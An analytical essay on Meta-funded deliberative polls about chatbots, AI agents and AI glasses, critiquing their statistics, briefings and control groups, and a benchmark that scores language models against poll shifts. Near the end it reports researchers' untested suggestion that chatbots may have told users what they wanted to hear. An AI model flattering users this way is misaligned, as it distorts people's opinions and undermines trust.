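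The 2023 proposal that chatbots use people's past conversations without informing them lost support among participants in all four countries.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants before | 5.08 | 4.14 | 5.04 | 5.11 |
| Participants after | 4.02 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.15 |
| Participants' change | -1.06 | -0.91 | -0.70 | -0.97 |
| Controls before | 5.75 | 4.43 | 5.07 | 5.14 |
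| Controls after | 5.85 | 3.98 | 4.85 | 4.77 |
| Controls' change | +0.09 | -0.45 | -0.21 | -0.37 |
| Difference in differences | -1.148 | -0.46 | -0.491 | -0.595 |
| Significant? | Yes, at 0.1% | No | Yes, at 5% | Yes, at 1% |

German participants lowered their average rating by 0.91 points, but the German controls lowered theirs by 0.45, so the difference in differences is:

(3.23 − 4.14) − (3.98 − 4.43) = −0.91 + 0.45 = −0.46

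About half of the German fall would apparently have happened without the forum. Perhaps the survey itself made people think about their chat histories. In Brazil the controls became slightly more favourable, so subtracting their change makes the participants' fall of 1.06 a little larger.

The last row of the table deals with chance. Even if the forum had no effect, the two groups would rarely change by exactly the same amount. A difference is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The German difference is not significant at this level, but the forum may still have had an effect in Germany. A 95% confidence interval centred on −0.46 that includes zero must also include −0.92, so the German data fit an effect of twice the estimated size about as well as no effect.

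The Spanish difference, −0.491, barely reaches statistical significance and is almost the same size as the German one, so the results don't show that the forum changed minds in Spain but not in Germany.

The consistent results across the four countries are more convincing evidence of a real effect. Each country held a separate deliberation with its own sample, and the difference in differences was negative in all of them. For the proposal to let users see and delete their chat history, it was positive in all four (0.567 in Brazil, 0.33 in Germany, 0.987 in Spain and 0.513 in the US), and significant in all but Germany. The forum very probably made participants less willing to accept undisclosed use of their conversations and keener on controls, though the wording of the proposals favoured that outcome.

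### Thirty significant differences out of 144

Chang and colleagues made the same calculation for 36 items in each of four countries and marked 30 of the 144 differences as significant: seven in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. If the forum had changed nothing, about 5% of the differences, or seven, would still have been significant by chance.

Thirty significant differences is well above the seven expected by chance, so the forum almost certainly changed some opinions, but the table doesn't show which of the 30 are due to chance. The ten differences significant at the 1% level are more reliable, since chance would produce only one or two. The American results are the weakest, with four significant differences where chance would produce about two.

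The control group matters most for the American results. Sixteen of the 36 American before-and-after changes are significant on their own, but only four are still significant after subtracting the control group's change. Some of the other twelve may be real, because the subtraction adds the random variation of a second group, which makes small effects harder to detect. The controls changed significantly on 13 of the 144 items, although none of their averages moved by more than 0.58 points.

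Thirty may also be too high a count. According to Stanford CDDRL, participants deliberated in 166 small groups, or about nine people each. Chang and colleagues used ordinary t-tests, which treat each participant as independent of the others. But if one persuasive speaker wins over her whole group, those nine changes of mind are closer to one piece of evidence than to nine. The usual correction multiplies the variance of the participants' average change by

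1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of the group and ρ measures how alike the changes within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ were only 0.05, the variance would grow by about 40% and the margin of error by almost a fifth. Several of the differences that only just passed at 5% would then fail.

Readers should also check which scale an average uses. In the table, the item on how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot had four possible answers instead of a rating scale, but Chang and colleagues describe the American participants' average of 2.18 as a rating from 0 to 10. On that scale, 2.18 would mean that the Americans strongly opposed disclosure, yet only 5.5% of them had chosen "never".

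The published averages make sense if the analysts numbered the answers from 1 for "every response" to 4 for "never", and counted "don't know" as 5. For the American participants before the event, this gives

0.336 × 1 + 0.272 × 2 + 0.304 × 3 + 0.055 × 4 + 0.033 × 5 = 2.18

The same coding reproduces the published averages for the other three countries to two decimal places. If the published averages use this coding, "don't know" counted as a more extreme answer than "never", and moving from "don't know" to "every response" changed a participant's score by four points. Two of the 30 significant differences, one Spanish and one American, come from this item, and both are hard to interpret.

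### Who turned up and where they started

Subtracting the controls' change works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without a forum. The gap in turnout between invited participants and controls (38.9% against 73.8% overall) makes that doubtful. It was widest in Brazil (31.7% against 76.7%) and narrowest in the United States (40.6% against 61.2%). In Spain, 58.8% of participants had at least some university education, compared with 46.4% of controls. (The report prints the participants' figure as "5880.0%".)

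The organisers sent the second survey only to the invited people who attended. About 2,400 others stayed away, and nobody knows how their opinions changed over the same weeks.

The participants' and controls' opinions also differed before anyone deliberated. Chance would produce about two significant differences among 36 items. Germany had 13, while the other three countries had between one and three. Chang and colleagues consider the German gaps small because both groups were on the same side of each question or near the middle. The widest gap was on letting informed users use chatbots however they like, including for romance, which the controls rated 4.83 and the participants 3.77.

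A constant gap doesn't affect the result, because the subtraction removes it. But a gap partly due to chance tends to shrink on its own. If some participants happened to be in an unusually critical mood when they took the first survey, their second answers would probably be closer to their usual opinions, whatever they did in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

It may explain some of the German results. Five of the eight significant German differences are on items where the groups' ratings already differed at the start, and in all five the gap shrank. On romance, the participants' rating rose to 4.31 while the controls' barely changed. The largest German difference, 1.009, is on whether chatbots should take information mainly from the user's national organisations. Participants raised their rating by 0.48 and controls lowered theirs by 0.53, so more than half of the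 apparent effect comes from people who did not attend the forum.

Brazil's result on undisclosed use of past conversations is more credible. Brazilian participants started 0.67 points below the controls and ended 1.83 points below them, whereas regression to the mean would have brought the groups closer together. However, people who already disliked the idea may have been easier to persuade with arguments against it.

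Even a perfect comparison would not show whether the change in Brazil came from the briefing, the discussion or the experts. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites experiments by Farrar and colleagues (2010) and Sandefur and colleagues (2022) that examine some parts of a deliberative poll separately.

### When fewer people answer "don't know"

Many participants have no opinion on a proposal at first but have one by the end. This can make support appear to grow when the balance of opinion has hardly changed. In the wearables forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked about AI glasses that work out what to capture but interrupt the wearer for permission. Support among US participants rose from 41.3% to 46.0%, and opposition rose from 29.4% to 32.9%. Both could rise because the share who didn't know or didn't answer fell from 14.9% to 4.4%.

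To see whether opinion moved, readers can calculate support among people who had an opinion:

support ÷ (100 − don't know)

This gives 41.3 ÷ 85.1 = 48.5% before the event and 46.0 ÷ 95.6 = 48.1% after it. The average rating also barely changed, from 5.57 to 5.61. The forum helped people form an opinion, which is one of its purposes, but the new opinions were divided in about the same proportions as the earlier ones.

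In other cases, leaving out respondents with no opinion removes only part of a change. In 2023, American support for preventing a chatbot with an entertaining personality from answering questions outside that role rose by 15.6 points, from 42.7% to 58.3%. Among those with an opinion, it rose by about 11 points. The difference in differences for this item, based on average ratings, was 0.28 and not statistically significant.

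A net change doesn't show how many people changed their minds. In Spain, the share who wanted humanlike chatbots rose from 37.7% to 53.7%, and Chang and colleagues conclude that 16% of Spanish participants changed their minds. But "don't know" answers fell by nearly six points, so some of the new supporters may have had no opinion to change. It is also possible that more than 16% changed their minds, since the table would look the same if 25% of participants had moved towards humanlike chatbots and 9% had moved away.

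### What people wanted from agents and glasses

Some opinions hardly changed. Brazilian support for personalising a chatbot's answers with the user's permission was 83.9% before the 2023 event and 83.2% after it. Chang and colleagues count such results as considered judgments too, because participants kept their opinions after hearing the arguments against them. A company deciding whether to ask for permission can use the 83% figure even though opinion was stable. But the figure is weak evidence about the briefing's influence, because a stable rating could mean that the briefing had no effect or that its pros and cons cancelled out.

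The summaries of the 2024 forum on agents mainly cover what participants favoured in the end. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially with transparency and user controls. They also preferred culturally adapted agents to standardised ones and liked humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues. Stanford CDDRL adds that they wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than have memory on by default or be asked only once. They were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks on their own if users can't see what the agent is doing.

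Participants in the United States and India expressed similar preferences at the 2025 industry forum. Meta reports that they supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were cautious about financial and medical ones. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and they wanted it to ask about their culture instead of guessing from their location or language. Meta and the lab summarise these findings in words and don't give the ratings from before the event. Readers therefore can't tell whether participants became cautious about medical tasks during the forum, possibly because of the briefing, or were already cautious when they arrived.

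The wearables results include ratings from before and after deliberation. Among US participants, opposition to glasses that always process their surroundings and automatically choose when to capture something rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. The largest change in any average rating was for letting workplaces and schools decide how people may use AI glasses there. That average rose from 6.53 to 7.83, and support grew from 62.7% to 80.4%. The average rating for having no rules on glasses in public fell from 4.24 to 3.20.

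The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also surveyed a control group twice for this forum, but its report compares the two groups only before the event and gives no difference in differences. As a rough guide, no control group's average moved by more than 0.58 points in the 2023 forum, so changes of more than a full point in 2025 probably had something to do with the event. It is much less certain that smaller changes did. For example, participants' support for letting people decide for themselves in a future where AI glasses are common rose by 0.56 points. The lab marks this rise as significant, but a control group could have moved about as far.

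### What participants learned

Participants also took a five-question knowledge test about chatbots before and after the 2023 event. Chang and colleagues say the briefing contained all the answers, so the test measures fairly directly how much of the briefing participants absorbed, although they could have learned the same facts from an expert or from each other.

Participants learned most about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots sometimes present as fact. Correct answers rose from 39.5% to 60.0% in Germany, from 34.0% to 49.6% in the United States and from 29.1% to 45.5% in Spain, but only from 25.3% to 32.7% in Brazil. The Brazilian score on how chatbots work fell by 1.7 points. On questions with a single correct answer, gains tended to come with fewer "don't know" answers, which suggests that participants were mostly filling gaps in their knowledge rather than correcting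 mistaken beliefs.

German participants' knowledge score on hallucinations rose 20.5 points, the same figure that Meta gave for the largest change in opinion at the 2023 forum. The largest change in opinion on any proposal in Chang and colleagues' country tables is a 16.1-point rise in American opposition to undisclosed use of past conversations, so Meta probably mistook the German knowledge gain for a change in opinion.

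US participants in the wearables forum took a similar test in 2025.

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| What a hallucination is | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| What data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

Participants learned the definitions much better than how the technology works. The small rise on the data question is not significant. If that question had four options, guessing would have produced a score of about 25%, so a tempting wrong answer may have attracted many people. Neither the 2023 report nor the 2025 one gives knowledge scores for the control group. But few people come across a definition of frontier AI by accident, so the forum probably caused most of the 27.5-point gain.

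These scores show that participants took in at least some of the briefing, which they must do before it can influence them, but not whether the briefing was balanced. A one-sided briefing can also correctly teach people what a hallucination is.

### Why views of AI became more positive

Participants thought better of AI after every forum for which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has published figures, and of all the results, this one most suggests a slanted briefing. The lab combined three questions, on AI's effects on everyday life, work and personal life, into one measure of whether people think AI has a positive impact.

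| Forum | Country | Before | After | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, chatbots | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 4.1 |
| 2023, chatbots | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| 2023, chatbots | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 4.6 |
| 2023, chatbots | US | 49.8% | 54.4% | 4.6 |
| 2024, agents | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | 11.5 |
| 2024, agents | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | 11.8 |
| 2024, agents | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | 8.4 |
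| 2024, agents | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | 11.7 |
| 2024, agents | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | 1.1 |
| 2025, wearables | US | 38.2% | 47.2% | 9.0 |

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab makes two mistakes in its comments on these figures. It writes that the US figure after deliberation fell by 9.7 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, from 54.4% to 47.2%, but the difference is 7.2 points. In the same sentence, it attributes the 47.2% to the industry forum, although the table's introduction lists the wearables forum as the 2025 source. Chang and colleagues make a smaller mistake when they write that a majority in each country thought AI had a positive impact and that more did so after deliberating, since the US figure before the event was 49.8%, just short of a majority.

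The American samples from 2023 and 2025 contain different people, so the fall in positive views of AI between them doesn't show that any individual became less positive. But the fall was larger than the effect of the 2025 forum, since Americans in 2025 were less positive after a weekend of deliberation than Americans in 2023 had been before one.

None of the published comparisons with control groups covers this question. The 2023 comparison covered only the proposals, and the wearables report has no control figures from after the event. For 2024, Stanford CDDRL reports that participants and controls had similar attitudes to AI at the start, but not how the controls' attitudes changed. Public opinion might well drift by a point or two between surveys, which would be enough to explain the change in South Africa. It is much less likely to have risen by more than 11 points in Nigeria, Turkey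 and India within one forum.

Stanford CDDRL says the 2023 rise was especially notable among people who had been unfamiliar with AI. Alice Siu sees the rise as a sign of "the value of informed discussion". She may be right, but people who know little about a subject would also be the easiest to win over with a one-sided briefing. These participants also had the most to gain from trying a chatbot themselves.

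Many participants did try a chatbot. In 2023, the share who had used one rose by more than the share with a positive view of AI in all four countries. In Brazil, for example, the rises were 12.3 and 4.1 points. Pleasant first experiences could therefore account for the whole change in Brazil, Germany and the United States, even if some new users did not become more positive. In Spain, the rises were 9.4 and 8.8 points, so almost every new user would have had to change from a negative or undecided view to a positive one. In Turkey in 2024, the share who had used AI grew from nearly 70% to 84%. Trying a chatbot probably explains part of the change in views, but most likely not all of it.

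A drop in "don't know" answers may explain another part of the rise. The lab doesn't publish their share for this question, but on the related question of whether AI glasses would help people do what they want in daily life, it fell from 15.0% to 8.0%. If the shares were the same here, support among Americans with an opinion would have risen from 44.9% to 51.3% in 2025, or by 6.4 points instead of 9.0.

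Participants also enjoyed the forums. In 2023 they rated the event 8 out of 10 or higher in every country, and 87% of US participants in the wearables forum found the event valuable. A good weekend discussing AI on software that uses AI may have made them feel more warmly towards AI in general. But they weren't simply trying to please Meta, since they turned against undisclosed use of their conversations in 2023 and against glasses that continuously monitor their surroundings in 2025. Some may also have become more positive about AI because the discussion led them to imagine it with the safeguards they wanted.

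Chang and colleagues asked about eight statements on chatbots, three favourable and five critical, before and after the 2023 event. Changes in agreement can help show whether the information itself was one-sided, because a promotional briefing should raise agreement with the favourable statements and lower it with the critical ones.

| Statement about chatbots | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
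| They save companies time and resources | +0.3 | +5.4 | +9.8 | +4.4 |
| They help people become more creative | +4.9 | +9.1 | +6.8 | +4.7 |
| People will feel less lonely with them | +0.1 | +7.6 | +10.6 | +5.7 |
| They replicate biases in their training data | +2.9 | +3.9 | +11.3 | +11.7 |
| They raise concerns about privacy and data security | +1.9 | +9.7 | +7.4 | +2.3 |
| They may misinterpret questions or give wrong answers | -1.7 | +4.3 | +3.2 | -0.2 |
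| They increase the spread of fake news | -8.4 | +0.9 | -1.0 | +0.1 |
| They will make students lose the ability to think critically | -7.1 | -1.9 | -4.4 | -0.7 |

The largest increase in the table is for the criticism that chatbots replicate biases. The share of Americans who agreed with it rose from 57.3% to 69.0%. Chang and colleagues don't mark this change as significant, although they do mark the slightly smaller increase in Spain. A change of nearly 12 points among 393 people would normally pass a significance test easily, so either the mark is missing or the analysts tested average ratings instead of percentages.

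A purely promotional briefing is therefore unlikely, but the favourable statements gained more agreement than the critical ones. Agreement with the favourable statements rose in all 12 cases, by an average of 5.8 points, while agreement with the critical ones rose in 12 of 20 cases, by an average of 1.7 points. Fewer "don't know" answers could raise agreement with both kinds of statement, but they don't explain the difference. The comparison is rough because it depends on which eight statements the organisers chose and has no control group.

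Stanford CDDRL reports that agreement with the statement about loneliness also fell in the 2024 forum, although it had risen in all four countries in 2023. So deliberation doesn't always increase agreement with favourable statements, but the 2024 forum involved different countries, a different briefing and a different technology, any of which could explain the reversal.

In 2023, the criticisms that gained support in every country were about how chatbots handle data, and the only one that lost support in every country was about their effects on students. A briefing that explained biased training data well but covered schools only briefly could have produced this result, as could a small-group discussion in which a teacher reassured the parents.

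## Separating the briefing's effect from discussion and expert answers

Suppose a woman rates a proposal 6 in the first survey and 3 in the second. Between the surveys, she reads the briefing, hears eight strangers discuss the proposal, listens to six experts and perhaps talks it over with her sister. The ratings show that her view changed, and a control group can show whether similar people would have changed theirs anyway, but neither shows what changed her mind.

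The control groups in Meta's forums can't help with this because they skipped every stage, as Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Polarization*. To separate the stages, researchers need an extra survey partway through, or a group that gets only part of the programme. If some people get information but no discussion or experts, the total splits in two:

effect of the forum = (information only − nothing) + (full programme − information only)

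The part in the first brackets is the effect of information alone, and the rest is the added effect of discussion and experts on people who already have that information.

A briefing can influence both the discussion and the expert answers. If it leaves out bystanders who don't want strangers to film them, the omission may not change a participant's rating while she reads at home. But her group may then not discuss bystanders the next day or ask the experts about them. The briefing's content could therefore matter a good deal even if the information had no effect by itself.

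### An airport and a tax in New Haven

In March 2002, 133 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns spent a weekend discussing how much passenger service the regional airport should offer and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues built an experiment into this deliberative poll, which they describe in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*.

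Before the discussions, everyone received a briefing on both the airport and revenue sharing. The researchers randomly assigned eight small groups to discuss the airport and question a panel about it on Saturday morning, while the other eight did the same with revenue sharing. All the participants then filled in the survey before switching issues for the afternoon.

By then, everyone had had the chance to read about revenue sharing, but only half had discussed it. The researchers measured how much people preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to leaving each town in control of its own revenue, on a scale from −1 to 1. This preference rose by 0.313 among those who had discussed revenue sharing and fell by 0.012 among those who had discussed the airport. (One sentence in the working paper swaps the two groups, but J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation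 on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, confirms that the revenue-sharing group moved.) Once the airport groups had discussed revenue sharing too, their preference rose by 0.318.

The briefing alone apparently had no average effect on this issue. One possible reason is that people hardly read it, in which case even a slanted briefing couldn't have persuaded them. By Saturday lunchtime, the airport groups' score on factual questions about revenue sharing had risen by only 6.3 percentage points, compared with 40.4 in the groups that had discussed it. Each score is based on very few questions, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap is large.

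The airport results were different. The preference for expanding passenger service over ending it fell by 0.168 in the groups that had discussed the airport and by 0.085 in those that hadn't. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.392), and neither half of the sample changed much during the rest of the weekend. Much of the shift therefore seems to have come before the airport discussions began. Farrar and colleagues suspect that casual conversations with family, friends and colleagues had more effect than solitary reading. Local news could also have contributed, since the region's main newspaper ran 13 articles on airport expansion in the two months before the event. Comparing the two halves can't rule that out, because both could read the same newspaper.

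Farrar and colleagues attribute the contrast to how familiar the issues were. In the year before the poll, that newspaper ran 74 articles on the airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. People had probably already formed views about the airport, so their opinions had less room to change over the weekend. If this is right, opinions on whether chatbots may use old conversations should shift as those on revenue sharing did, because few people had thought about the question in 2023. Opinions about whether AI is good for society may be more like those about the airport. The explanation is based on only two issues, though, and they differed in other ways too.

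The experiment also can't separate the effect of the small groups from that of the experts, since every session included both. Farrar and colleagues list this among the questions they leave open. They explain that they varied only the order of the issues because, if participants had substantially different experiences, only some would get the best one and there would be fewer people from whom to estimate informed opinion. That is a serious drawback with 133 participants, but a much smaller one with the 6,342 in Meta's 2022 forum, where giving participants different versions of the briefing would still have left thousands with each.

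### A film about natural gas in Tanzania

A larger experiment included a group that received only information. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 2,000 adults across Tanzania about how to use the revenue from natural gas discovered off the country's coast. One randomly chosen group went to a meeting and watched a documentary about gas. Another watched the same documentary at the same kind of meeting, then took part in a two-day deliberative poll with nationally known experts and small groups of fifteen.

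On a knowledge test, both groups showed similar gains. But the people who had only watched the film did not measurably change their opinions on any of the six topics, which ranged from exporting gas to overseeing the revenue. Those who also deliberated changed theirs significantly. For example, they became more favourable to independent oversight and much less favourable to paying the revenue out to households in cash. Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017) add in an earlier report on the project, *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*, that opinions did not shift among people in the same communities who did not take part in the deliberations.

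This is good evidence that people can absorb the facts in an information package without changing their opinions. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the pros and cons in a briefing. The film covered the gas discovery and other countries' experience with oil, gas and mining, so it was closer to the background section than to the arguments for and against each proposal. Watching a film in a meeting is also different from reading 50 pages at home.

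Deliberation in this experiment also gave participants new information, because experts spent part of the two days answering their questions. The answers didn't raise participants' test scores, so if they changed minds, it was probably through something other than the facts on the test. An expert might have explained, for example, why a particular government would struggle to pay cash to every household. Everyone who deliberated had also seen the film, so the experiment can't show what two days of discussion would have done without it.

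### How the briefing gets into the discussion

The moderators in New Haven tried to make sure their groups considered all the arguments in the briefing. A participant who had never opened it would have heard its contents from the moderator or her neighbour, and any change of mind would have counted as an effect of the session. The two experiments therefore don't show that only discussion matters.

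Stanford's video platform does something similar automatically. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) write that the platform uses language processing to find the arguments a group has discussed least, and suggests them privately to individual participants when it prompts them to speak. If the list of arguments comes from the briefing, as seems likely, the software can suggest only arguments that the drafters included.

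Studies comparing discussion formats suggest that something the formats share is important, but they don't identify it. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Finnish trial by Grönlund and colleagues (2024) that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. In Nepal, Reul and colleagues (2026) compared the platform with in-person meetings and found similar results, although participants on the platform had only audio. So the setting and the moderator don't seem to matter much. But if all the groups in a trial had the same briefing, as they would in a fair comparison of formats, their opinions would probably shift by similar amounts whether people were following the briefing or one another.

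Gelauff and colleagues also mention a deliberative poll experiment on AI in the public sector by Arnesen and colleagues (2024), which measured opinion shifts by comparing two treatment groups. This approach can avoid a weakness of Meta's forums, where a much smaller share of the invited people than of the controls completed the study. If organisers randomly assign people after they have agreed to attend, both groups consist of people willing to give up their time. But the comparison isolates the briefing's effect only if the groups differ in nothing else.

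### Opinions that move before anyone speaks

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that members of citizens' juries changed their attitudes more while gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussions. This seems to contradict the results from New Haven and Tanzania. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, cite the jury study in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, and their own experiment suggests one way to reconcile the findings.

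The study recruited Americans online and analysed the 1,173 who completed a discussion, in 391 groups of three. Each participant read a short neutral primer on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. They rated the policy on a seven-point scale and were then randomly assigned to spend seven minutes talking with a chatbot that asked about their reasoning, writing out their thoughts under printed instructions, or watching an unrelated video. They rated the policy again, discussed it by text with two others, and rated it a third time.

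The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral and help people examine their own views. During those seven minutes, chatbot users shifted by an average of 0.42 points in either direction, compared with 0.30 for people who wrote alone and 0.24 for those who watched the video. The order reversed during the group discussion, when video watchers shifted by 0.70 points and chatbot users by 0.55. From the first rating to the last, the shifts in the three conditions were almost the same, at 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79.

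Reflection with the chatbot apparently brought forward changes that would otherwise have happened in the discussion. A stage may therefore seem to produce most of the change partly because it comes first. If the jurors in Goodin and Niemeyer's work had talked before they read anything, more of the change might have been attributed to the discussion. If most of the change in a forum happened during the reading stage, its organizers could not conclude from this that the discussion was unnecessary, or that people would have reached different views without the reading.

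People who watched an irrelevant seven-minute video still shifted by an average of 0.24 points, because people don't give exactly the same answer twice. Averaging the size of shifts regardless of direction counts this variation as change, so a survey taken between the briefing and the discussion needs its own comparison group. The survey may also influence people, who might start defending a rating they have just written down. Li and colleagues asked only for a policy rating before the reflection stage because they worried that further questions would themselves make people reflect.

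The main limitation in measuring the briefing's influence is that participants gave their first rating after reading the primer, so any change it caused had already happened. The experiment also had no expert panel, and its three-person text chats were a more limited form of discussion than a weekend forum. A rating before the primer would have added one question per person and shown how much the primer contributed, although people asked to rate a policy they had never heard of might have given many arbitrary answers.

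### The 2026 reanalysis of Meta's forums

Goyal and colleagues went back to individual answers from Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums, which allowed them to study something that average ratings conceal. If everyone's rating of a proposal rises by one point, the people who liked it most at the start still like it most. If the average rises by one point because some sceptics were converted and some supporters grew doubtful, the order changes. They measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, τ (tau). It takes every possible pair of participants and checks whether the one who gave the higher rating before the event still gives the higher one afterwards:

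τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 1 means that every pair of people kept the same order. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before a forum and 5, 2 and 8 after it. Two of the three pairs kept their order and one swapped, so τ is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33.

Across the 44 opinion questions of the 2023 forum, the median τ was 0.327 among participants and 0.385 among controls. This means that about 66 in every 100 pairs kept their order among participants, compared with 69 among controls. The difference is small but consistent, with more reordering among participants on 41 of the 44 questions in 2023 and 69 of 71 in 2022. In 2022, the spread of ratings also widened on 28 questions among participants but on only two among controls.

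According to Goyal and colleagues, the reordering of participants suggests that they reconsidered their positions and did not merely drift together. It is evidence against a slanted briefing that moved everyone the same distance, but a slanted briefing could also move people by different amounts. Some people read all 50 pages, some skim them and some never start, and people who already agree with the text have less distance to move than those who don't. These differences would also reorder participants, as would careless answers to the last survey from people who were tired.

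Transcripts can help show whether the discussion changed people's minds. If a group hardly mentioned privacy but its members still turned against a chatbot that stores conversations, the discussion probably didn't persuade them. Goyal and colleagues could not check this for either Meta forum because they had no clean way to match the transcripts with the survey questions. They instead used *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 deliberation with 617 participants from 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. Eight of its survey questions matched the proposals on the agenda.

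A language model rated 6,232 statements from 116 small groups on whether they supported the proposal, justified their point, and added anything new. Groups in which people spoke more favourably about a proposal moved further towards it. One extra point of support, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a rise of 1.60 points in the group's average rating. Among people who said nothing about the proposal, the rise was 1.19 points. The link was stronger in groups that justified their statements better, while new arguments made no detectable difference.

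Goyal and colleagues caution that these results are not causal. A participant whom the briefing has already persuaded will speak in favour of a proposal and then rate it higher, so the conversation will seem to have caused the change. The figures for silent participants reduce this problem, since those participants can't have been voicing a change of mind that had already happened, but they had access to the briefing too.

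The analysis compares groups that discussed the same proposal after receiving the same briefing materials, so it can detect why one group moved more than another but would miss a slant that affected them all. If the briefing raised everyone's rating by a point, the differences between groups would stay the same. The novelty rating doesn't solve this problem, because it compares an argument with what earlier speakers in the group had said, and an argument copied from the briefing counts as new the first time someone says it aloud.

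### Judging chatbots by deliberative polls

What moves participants has become more important because researchers have started to use the polls as a standard for judging language models. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) wanted a way to tell whether a model influences its users' opinions for better or worse. People who disagree about taxes might still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change one's mind, even though they won't agree on which opinions a model should encourage. Hewitt and colleagues argue that if a model shifts opinions as the polls did, there is some reason to think its influence is benign.

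One study took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls. Thirty-six came from Meta's 2023 chatbot forum and the rest from polls on taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting. Then 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic, chatted for about ten minutes with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. A quarter of the participants chatted about travel instead. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

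Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the chats as well. The association was significant for Meta's proposals (p = 0.01) and for the others (p = 0.02), but there was no sign of it in the travel group. The six models hardly differed in their influence, although users found some much more enjoyable than others.

Any slant in the briefings carries over into this standard. For example, a fair briefing might have lowered the average rating of constantly recording glasses by 0.4 points, while the actual one left out bystanders and raised it by 0.3. A chatbot that mentions bystanders, and so lowers its users' ratings by 0.4, would then disagree with the benchmark on this proposal, while one that repeats the omission would agree with it. A slant that added the same amount to every rating would not affect the association, which depends only on differences between proposals.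 But general enthusiasm for chatbots would affect it, by raising ratings for proposals that give chatbots more freedom and lowering ratings for proposals that restrict them.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into a briefing and that nobody can make this choice "from a 'view from nowhere'". They also advise developers not to train models to match the polls, and they would be especially concerned about a model that departs from the polls in a way that profits its maker. More than half the proposals come from a forum that Meta paid for, so a model that closely matches the polls could deserve the same suspicion. The Meta part of the standard is also imprecise, because it rests on the answers of 393 Americans, and few of their shifts were clearly different from the control group's.

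The experiment also provides modest evidence that Meta's 2023 briefing was not unusually slanted. The organisers gave the models no briefing, only an instruction not to reveal their names, yet the models' users moved in broadly the same directions as the people at the forum. A slant found only in Meta's briefing would not have produced that match, but a slant common to both studies might have, since AI companies built all six models and the proposals had the same wording in both studies. The match is also a general pattern across 36 proposals, so it doesn't rule out a slant in the briefing on any one of them.

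Similar average shifts can also come from different processes. In the original polls, opinions moved closer together, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on average. After the chats, opinions were slightly more spread out and the party gap was about the same as before. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a stranger from the other party is less likely to do.

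### Learning, persuasion or deference

Even if researchers could show that a briefing caused a particular shift, they might still disagree about whether to worry. The woman who lowered her rating from 6 to 3 may have been rating a chatbot that uses people's past conversations without telling them. She may have learned from the briefing that companies can keep such conversations for years. She may have known that already, but cared more after reading an argument about consent. Or she may have found the subject tiresome and followed the panelists she found sensible, who seemed to be against the chatbot.

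Learning, persuasion and deference can all lead a participant to the same survey answer. Defenders of deliberative polls attribute changes of opinion mostly to learning or to persuasion by good reasons. Farrar and colleagues describe opinions after deliberation as those of people who know what they support and why. Hewitt and colleagues assume that participants change their minds mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse. A sceptic can accept all the results and still argue that participants were deferring to the organisers' text.

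The boundaries are not sharp. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002), whom Farrar and colleagues cite, distinguish facts from "empirical premises", which are claims about how the world works that remain open to debate. For example, it is a fact that a company stores conversations, but a premise that most users would delete them if they could. A participant who picks up that premise from a briefing will feel that she has learned something, but she has also been led, because the drafters chose it over its rivals.

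Deference to experts is sometimes reasonable. A participant who can't tell whether deleted data is really gone has good reason to believe an engineer who can. She has less reason to adopt the engineer's opinion about whether companies should keep the data, because that depends on what people value. A rating from 0 to 10 doesn't separate these two kinds of deference.

The three explanations do predict different things, which researchers could check.

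| What to check | If it was learning | If it was persuasion | If it was deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved most | People who learned a fact relevant to the proposal | People who found an argument convincing | People who trusted the source most |
| What she gives as her reason | The fact | The argument | Who said it |
| What happens if organisers credit the same text to a less trusted source | Her rating changes about as much, if she believes the fact | Her rating changes somewhat less | Her rating hardly changes |
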